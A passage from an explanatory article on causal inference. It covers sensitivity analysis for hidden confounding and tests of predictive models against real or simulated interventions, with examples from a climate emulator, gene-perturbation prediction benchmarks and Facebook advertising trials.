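where V, Z and both noises are independent with variance 1. X has no effect on Y, but a regression of Y on X and V gives X a slope of 0.5. It also gives V a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 1, because X now gets part of the credit. V therefore seems to explain only 10 percent of the variation in Y left over by X, although Z explains 33 percent of what X and V leave over. An analyst who correctly believes that Z is just like V, and uses these apparent strengths, would lower her estimate from 0.5 to only 0.31. Cinelli and Hazlett's corrected comparison lowers it to 0.

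Their correction assumes that the hidden cause is unrelated to the recorded variables, or considers only the part of it that those variables don't explain. It also can't show that the comparison is fair. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) repeats a warning from the literature that bias from measured variables need not be informative about bias from unmeasured ones. For example, a hotel may record the season and day of the week but not a local trade fair that its managers considered when they raised prices. Researchers can also make a result look robust by choosing a weak variable for comparison, so readers should ask why a hidden cause couldn't be stronger than the chosen variable.

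### Numbers without judgment and bounds that decide nothing

The E-value depends only on the risk ratio, so researchers can easily report it without thinking about confounders. VanderWeele and Ding introduced it partly to stop researchers from choosing convenient assumptions, but they warn that it needs context. If two studies of breastfeeding both have an E-value of 2.5, a study that adjusted for income, education, occupation and wealth is more robust than one that adjusted only for college education. This is because a hidden cause would need associations of that strength beyond everything the study already adjusted for. The E-value also doesn't account for measurement error, missing data or biased selection of cases.

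Cinelli and Hazlett reject any universal threshold for their measures. A robustness value of 15 percent may not be reassuring in a poorly controlled study, while a smaller value may be enough if researchers know what determined who received the treatment.

The conclusion can also depend on which kind of confounding the analyst limits. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022) reanalyzes a study that includes people's views on cutting spending on the poor. When the analysis limited only the hidden causes' relation to the treatment, they needed to be just 3 percent as strong as the recorded causes to overturn the result, compared with 54 percent when it also limited their effect on the outcome. Reporting only the second number would make the finding look robust, so an analyst should either choose the limits before seeing the results or report both numbers.

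Some bounds are narrow enough to settle an argument. Frauen, Imrie and colleagues trace the method to 1959 work by Jerome Cornfield and others, which showed that hidden confounding could not reasonably explain the association between smoking and lung cancer. Other bounds are too wide to guide a decision, such as the range with Γ = 2 in the drug example, which includes both a large benefit and some harm. With no limit on Γ, the range for any drug of this kind is 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero.

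*Long Story Short* estimates how strongly demand responds to price, but its estimates have robustness values of only about 1 to 2 percent. Confounding that weak could make the data compatible with no response or a very strong one, and according to the paper, unrecorded differences in income could plausibly cause that much. A more accurate network would not narrow this range much, but better income data might.

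## Checking answers against real or simulated interventions

When a bound is too wide to guide a decision, the best remedy is to change X and see what happens. In the running example, it is impossible to tell from passive records, however many there are, whether the effect of X is 2, 1 or 0. An experimenter could instead set X at random in 40 new cases, keeping its variance at 2. Everything else that affects Y has a variance of 5, so the slope of Y on X would have a standard error of about √(5/(2 · 40)) = 0.25. If the original model is true, the estimate will usually be between 0.5 and 1.5, and the experiment will nearly always rule out both 0 and 2.

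Researchers have run large-scale checks of this kind in climate science, cell biology and advertising. The predictors often failed, for a different reason in each field.

### Sea temperature and carbon dioxide in a climate emulator

The Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE), from the Allen Institute for AI, is a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as input for the next step. Users supply other inputs, including sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide concentration. Such emulators run about 100 times as fast as physics-based climate models, so researchers want to use them to explore climates that nobody has observed.

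*Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) examines two earlier emulator versions trained on output from SHiELD, a physics-based model. Both reproduced SHiELD's climate well under conditions like those in training. Because SHiELD can also simulate other conditions, the team could check the emulators' answers to what-if questions against its simulations.

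One version was trained on simulations of the climate since 1940. When the researchers warmed the sea surface by 4 °C everywhere and left carbon dioxide at historical levels, this version predicted slight warming over the oceans and cooling over land. When they used historical sea temperatures but held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level, it predicted too little warming near the surface between 1980 and 2020, only about 0.3 °C.

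The other version had trained on stable climates with one, two and four times the recent carbon dioxide concentration. After an abrupt quadrupling, the atmosphere should adjust gradually because the ocean takes years to warm, but this version's lower atmosphere reached its final state in about 90 days. Its stratosphere did so in less than 15 days, compared with about 60 in SHiELD. Global precipitation fell by almost 1 millimeter per day, roughly ten times too much.

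Hidden confounding can't explain these errors, since both causes were inputs. The problem was that warm seas and high carbon dioxide went together in the training data, so the data contained little information about what either does alone. In a linear regression on two inputs with correlation r, the standard error of each slope is larger than with uncorrelated inputs by a factor of

1/√(1 − r²).

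At r = 0.99 this is about 7, so it takes about 50 times as many records to estimate the slopes equally well.

Clark and colleagues therefore used SHiELD to simulate climates in which the two causes vary independently. In nine simulations of five years each, the sea surface warmed steadily by 1 °C a year, while the carbon dioxide concentration jumped to a new level every 30 days:

concentration = 2ⁿ · C, with n drawn at random between −2 and 2.

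The central value C was one, two or four times the recent concentration, so the levels ranged from a quarter of the recent concentration to 16 times as much. The 30-day interval gave the stratosphere time to adjust to each new level.

They trained a new emulator on 30 years of these simulations, 30 years of historical simulations and 30 years of stable climates. For comparison, they trained the same network on 45 years of historical simulations and 45 years of stable climates, again 90 years in total. They trained both emulators with and without a constraint that conserves energy, and repeated everything with a second random seed.

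| Test | Earlier version | New network without the random-CO₂ data | New network with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical seas, carbon dioxide fixed at the 1979 level | Too little warming | About right near the surface, too cold in the stratosphere | Accurate |
| Seas 4 °C warmer, historical carbon dioxide | Land cools | Better, but still inaccurate | Typical error of 0.22 °C |
| Carbon dioxide abruptly quadrupled | Adjusts almost at once | Still too fast, and in the wrong state after ten years | Accurate |

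The random-CO₂ data made the difference. Without them, a network constrained to conserve energy responded more slowly to quadrupled carbon dioxide, but its response was still wrong. A network trained on them approximately conserved energy even without the constraint. Bai likewise had partial success retraining Chronos-2 on randomized series while keeping the prediction task the same.

A team that had run only the mildest test, in the first row, could easily have concluded that the new data were unnecessary.

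### From the simulator to the real climate

These tests measure agreement with SHiELD, and the emulator inherits SHiELD's errors. Clark and colleagues note that only a simulator can produce training data with arbitrary carbon dioxide levels. The tests also resemble the new training data, which include both uniform ocean warming and sudden changes in carbon dioxide. The emulator has no inputs for other greenhouse gases or for aerosols, so it can't predict their effects. One of four 1,000-year runs shifted abruptly into a different climate in year 506, apparently for reasons unrelated to the random-CO₂ data.

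Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025), in *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, tested a version of ACE trained on a reconstruction of the real weather since 1940. They divided the oceans into 109 overlapping patches, warmed or cooled one patch at a time by up to 2 °C, and recorded the change in the Earth's radiation balance. The map of these responses resembled those from physics-based models and mostly made physical sense. But when they used the map to calculate the combined effect of the warming since 1940, the result didn't show the expected downward trend.

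Nobody can check the map directly, because satellites measure only the total energy imbalance, which also includes the direct effects of greenhouse gases and aerosols. But adding up the map's individual effects and comparing the total with what physics implies revealed a problem, even though the map looked plausible.

Past climates can also be used as a test. Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test*, trained ocean emulators on a simulated preindustrial climate, then gave them the winds and heat flows from a simulation of the world 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit was different. Almost all ocean temperatures in that simulation were within the range of the training data. The emulators reproduced the large-scale pattern of change near the surface but underestimated its size, and they did not reproduce slow changes in the deep ocean. Further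 training that lowered the error in the preindustrial climate did not reliably improve the response to the new conditions, which agrees with the earlier finding that convection networks can forecast well even when their sensitivities are wrong.

### Predicting what happens when a gene changes

In cell biology, the training data already come from interventions. Researchers use the gene-editing technology CRISPR to raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene in many cells, then measure the activity of thousands of other genes. They can't test every combination of genes in every kind of cell, so they train networks to predict the results of experiments nobody has run. Some of these networks are foundation models, pretrained on measurements from millions of cells.

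*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep learning models with deliberately simple rules. The first test used data from an experiment that activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes in a line of cancer cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half.

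The simple rule added up the changes caused by each gene in the pair. It used no data on pairs, yet all seven networks had substantially larger errors than it did. The rule can't predict interactions, where activating two genes together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. But the networks were no better at finding interactions than a rule that always predicts no change from untreated cells.

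The second test was on genes that were not perturbed in the training data. The simplest rule always predicted the average result over all perturbations in training, whichever gene was perturbed. None of the networks that could be tested this way consistently beat this rule or a simple linear model.

The only approach that consistently beat all others was a linear model that had learned to represent each perturbation from similar experiments in another cell line. Representations that foundation models had learned from large collections of ordinary cells helped only slightly. Data from other interventions were evidently more useful for predicting new ones than a much larger amount of observational data.

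### The dispute over scores

The result led to a dispute about how to measure success. *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) argues that common scores reward networks for predicting the average response. Many perturbations cause similar changes whichever gene they target, for example because damaged cells stop dividing. *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) found that in one large experiment, 46 percent of perturbed cells were in the phase before DNA copying, compared with 25 percent of unperturbed cells. A prediction of only these shared changes can score well without any information about the targeted gene.

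An invented example shows how much the choice of score matters. Suppose the true changes across genes are the sum of a shared part with variance 4 and an independent part, specific to the perturbation, with variance 1. A network predicts the shared part exactly and estimates the specific part with an independent error of variance 2.

| Prediction | Mean squared error | Correlation with the true changes | Correlation after subtracting the shared part |
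|---|---|---|---|
| Shared part only | 1 | 0.89 | None |
| Shared part plus the guess | 2 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Shared part plus one third of the guess | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

On the first two scores, the average response beats the network in the second row, although only the network has information about the specific perturbation. The critics are right that these scores can hide such information. But the third row shows that the network could have beaten the average on every score by making more cautious guesses, which training on squared error should teach it to do. Losing to the average is therefore still a sign of a fault, at least for someone who wants to use the predictions as they are.

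*Systema* proposes measuring changes relative to the average perturbed cell, which removes the part that perturbations share. With this measure, Viñas Torné and colleagues found that predicting the effects of new perturbations is much harder than standard scores suggest, though some methods partly recovered the effects for groups of genes with related functions.

*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* tests the scores used to judge predictions. A good score should clearly separate an uninformative prediction from a nearly ideal one, which the team constructs using duplicate data. Across 14 datasets, squared error and the correlation between predicted and measured changes from untreated cells often failed this test. On scores that passed, deep networks beat the average response and linear models, and sometimes beat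 adding up single-gene effects.

*AmbiModBench* (2026) includes a similar check. It mixes the average response with increasing amounts of an independent measurement of the same perturbation and records how much each score changes. It also shuffles the gene labels. Shuffling doesn't change a score that compares only the overall distributions of changes, so such a score can't show whether a network has predicted the right genes.

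The 2026 comparisons have not found a clear best method. The largest, *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026), covers 13 methods, 25 datasets and 24 scores. Most methods' predictions had a correlation above 0.95 with the measured gene activity in most datasets, largely because perturbed cells resemble unperturbed ones. The methods did much worse at identifying which genes had changed. For new single-gene perturbations, PerturbNet had a mean overlap of 0.56 with the true list of changed genes, while most others failed in several datasets. Simple rules often did best on pairs of genes perturbed together when the training data included at least one of the two. No method consistently transferred to new cell types.

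Smaller comparisons also give mixed results. In *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026), random forests, which combine many decision trees, did best on six datasets, and predicting the average response remained competitive. One of the two best random forests used representations from a foundation model, so pretraining may be useful even when the complete network is not. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports that its method did as well as or better than deep models on a related task, predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known treatment.

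*Where Simple Baselines Fail* argues that the question of whether networks beat simple rules is badly posed. In about 40 percent of its evaluations, a simple rule already came close to the best possible score, so a network had little room to improve. In others, a reproducible effect remained unexplained. The choice of test cases can also make a simple rule look better than it is. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen found that a majority vote for each gene was 62 to 80 percent accurate on curated tests, but its accuracy fell sharply on the full data.

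Some deep networks probably contain information about the effects of specific genes. But before using one, a biologist should compare its predictions with the average response and the sum of single-gene effects. The comparison should use the type of cell she studies and a metric on which a repeat of the experiment would score well.

### Advertising effects with and without trials

Online advertising makes it possible to compare hundreds of observational estimates with randomized trials. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analyzed 663 advertising experiments on Facebook. Each experiment randomly assigned users to a test group that could see the advertisements or a control group that could not. In a typical test group, about 77 percent of users saw at least one advertisement. The researchers used the random assignment to estimate the advertisements' effect on the users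 who saw them. When nobody in the control group sees the advertisements, this effect equals the difference in average outcomes between the two groups divided by the share of the test group who saw one.

They then ignored the control groups, as if the advertiser had run an ordinary campaign. Within each test group, they compared users who saw the advertisement with users who did not, adjusting for more than 5,000 features, including age, interests, past purchases and Facebook's estimates of how likely each user was to respond. They used deep networks to predict who would see the advertisement and who would respond to it. For one estimate, they combined these predictions in a version of double machine learning that lets the effect vary between users. For another, they compared users with similar predicted chances of seeing the advertisement.

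The table shows the median lift, which is the percentage by which advertising increased the outcome among people who saw it.

| Outcome | Randomized trials | Double machine learning | Matching | Median error of double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% | 115 points |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a shopping cart | 18% | 58% | 176% | 103 points |
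| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% | 57 points |

(The median error is not the difference between the medians, because individual estimates can be too high or too low. The version that Gordon and colleagues published in 2023 has slightly different figures.)

Double machine learning came closer to the trial's estimate than a raw comparison did in about four fifths of cases, so the adjustment removed some confounding. But its estimate still differed significantly from the trial's in about three quarters of cases. More accurate outcome predictions did not consistently come with more accurate effect estimates.

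Gordon and colleagues consider this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". An auction determines who sees each advertisement, using information about the user at that moment, and platforms typically don't keep all of it. The 5,000 features are therefore not a complete adjustment set, and a better network could not supply the missing information. Estimation errors were larger for campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser than for those aimed at new customers, perhaps because people in the first group are more likely to buy anyway.

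### Using past trials to predict new ones

Results of many trials can also serve as training data. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023), by the same three researchers, treats each finished trial as one training case. The inputs describe the campaign, and the target is the effect the trial measured. A random forest trained on these cases then estimates the effects of campaigns that had no control group.

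The inputs can include heavily confounded quantities, such as the number of purchases that followed a click. They would not belong in an adjustment set, but here they only help predict an effect that randomization has already measured. The method uses no what-if queries.

With 2,226 trials from Meta, PIE explained 88 percent of the variance in effects per dollar for campaigns outside the training data. The usual industry measure, which credits an advertisement with purchases made within seven days of a click, explained 19 percent. With only 50 training trials, PIE explained 37 percent, rising to 72 percent with 400 trials and 81 percent with 1,600.

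Accuracy also depended on how much a campaign differed from those in the training data. The method explained 87 percent of the variance for new campaigns by advertisers in the training data, but 72 percent for advertisers it had never seen. Leaving all travel companies out of training lowered the share of variance explained for travel campaigns by 25 percentage points. Predicting across years lowered the share explained by about 21 points, and predicting campaigns for new customers from campaigns for existing ones lowered it by less than one point.

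### Choosing which interventions to test

The most informative interventions to test are usually the ones somebody is considering. A hotel chain that plans to change prices by 5 to 20 percent should test changes in that range, including the largest, because a mild test can miss a serious fault, as it did with the climate emulator. The chain should choose the dates or hotels at random, because managers might otherwise pick quiet weeks for discounts.

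Inputs that normally change together need to vary separately. If the chain usually advertises in the same weeks as it offers discounts, it should run some weeks with only a discount, some with only advertising, some with both and some with neither. These four combinations also show whether the combined effect equals the sum of the two separate effects. As in the tests of forecasters, including a change that should have no effect helps.

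A price cut at one hotel can draw guests from the chain's other hotels nearby, so the experiment should also count sales at those hotels. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) recommends comparing total sales between randomized groups, wherever customers buy. For the hotels, this could mean randomizing whole towns.

### How many interventions, and how many cases of each

Precise estimates require many randomized cases. In the running example, 40 cases give a standard error of 0.25, and reducing it to 0.025 takes 4,000. Advertising effects are small relative to the natural variation in purchases, and a quarter of the trials in *Close Enough?* had less than a 50 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent lift. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) explains that trials are unbiased but too noisy to measure each advertisement's contribution. Models trained on passive data are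 precise but may be biased, so Amazon uses trials to calibrate them.

Noise in a trial also makes a predictor look worse than it is. If the errors of the trials and the predictor are independent, then on average

(gap between prediction and trial)² = (error of the prediction)² + (standard error of the trial)².

If the gap is typically 0.5 and the trials have a standard error of 0.3, the predictor's typical error is √(0.25 − 0.09) = 0.4.

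More cases of one intervention make its result more precise, but finding out how the predictor does on other interventions requires testing more of them. For example, a million cells with the same gene switched off provide very little evidence about whether a network will correctly predict the effect of switching off another gene. If the budget covers a fixed number of cases and the goal is to predict untested interventions, it is usually better to spread the cases over many interventions, as long as each result remains precise enough to compare the predictor with simple rules.

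### Holding out interventions

If researchers also use the experimental results to train or repair the predictor, they must keep some out of training for testing. Which results they hold out should depend on how the predictor will be used. A random split of cells would put cells with the same gene switched off in both the training and test data, so a network could do well by memorizing that gene's effect. To test predictions for new genes, researchers have to hold out every cell in which certain genes were switched off, and to test predictions for next year's campaigns, they have to hold out the latest year of data.

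Someone who tries 20 versions of a model and keeps the one that best matches the held-out experiments will overestimate its accuracy if they judge it by those same experiments. Clark and colleagues avoided this by choosing between versions based on their errors in stable climates and saving tests such as the abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide for the end.

The result should be compared with the score of the best simple rule (such as predicting no effect, the average effect or the sum of separate effects) and with the agreement between two runs of the same experiment. No predictor can be expected to exceed that agreement by much. A correlation of 0.6 with the measured effects may be excellent if repeated experiments also correlate at 0.6, but useless if predicting the average effect already achieves 0.9.

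### How far a passed test carries

Suppose a team draws 30 interventions at random from a list of those it might make, and the predictor is accurate enough on all 30. If it were not accurate enough on more than a tenth of the list, the probability of this result would be below 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. The team can therefore be fairly confident that the predictor is accurate enough on at least nine tenths of the list. The team can't tell from this calculation which interventions the predictor would get wrong, if any, and the calculation doesn't apply to interventions outside the list.

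For interventions that were not tested, the argument depends on the mechanism being the same. The climate emulator's success with uniformly warmer seas is good evidence about SHiELD's response to a uniform warming of 3 °C, weaker evidence about warming in one ocean basin, and no evidence about aerosols. Li and colleagues found that the difference between two cell types before treatment only partly predicts whether a treatment's effect transfers between them. It also matters whether the cells respond to the treatment through the same processes, and finding that out usually requires biological knowledge or another experiment.

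Checks can also go out of date, as the loss of accuracy across years in the advertising data shows. One solution is to keep experimenting. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* proposes withholding advertisements from a random part of every audience, so that new evidence about effects accumulates during normal business. A hotel chain could similarly set prices at random within a narrow range on a few nights each month. This would cost some revenue but show when the predictor has stopped working.

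### When experiments are impossible

Sometimes experimenters can influence X but not set it. Facebook can't make people look at an advertisement, so it randomizes who is eligible to see one. A hotel company that can't dictate prices to its managers could randomly vary the prices it recommends. Dividing the resulting change in bookings by the resulting change in prices then estimates the effect of price for hotels that follow the recommendations, provided that the recommendations affect bookings only through price.

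Some past events may have changed X for reasons unrelated to the outcome's other causes, and these can be used to test the predictor. A computer error that gave some hotels the wrong price for a weekend would be a good test, while a price cut in response to low demand would not. Researchers should choose these events before seeing how well the predictor does on them, because it's easy to find reasons afterwards to exclude the failures.

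If the system is well understood, a simulator can replace the experiment, as SHiELD did. Using several simulators with different assumptions shows which conclusions depend on the choice of simulator, although the simulators may all share a mistake. Experiments on a related system can also serve as a substitute. In the gene comparison by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, perturbation data from another cell line improved the predictions, with larger improvements for genes that were more similar in the two lines.

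Where none of this is available, the analyst has only a range from confounding sensitivity analysis and an effect estimate that depends on untested assumptions. That may still be enough for a decision. If raising prices is profitable at both ends of the range, the chain doesn't need to know the exact effect. If it's profitable at only one end, the chain could start with a small, easily reversed increase at a few randomly chosen hotels, which would also serve as the missing experiment.
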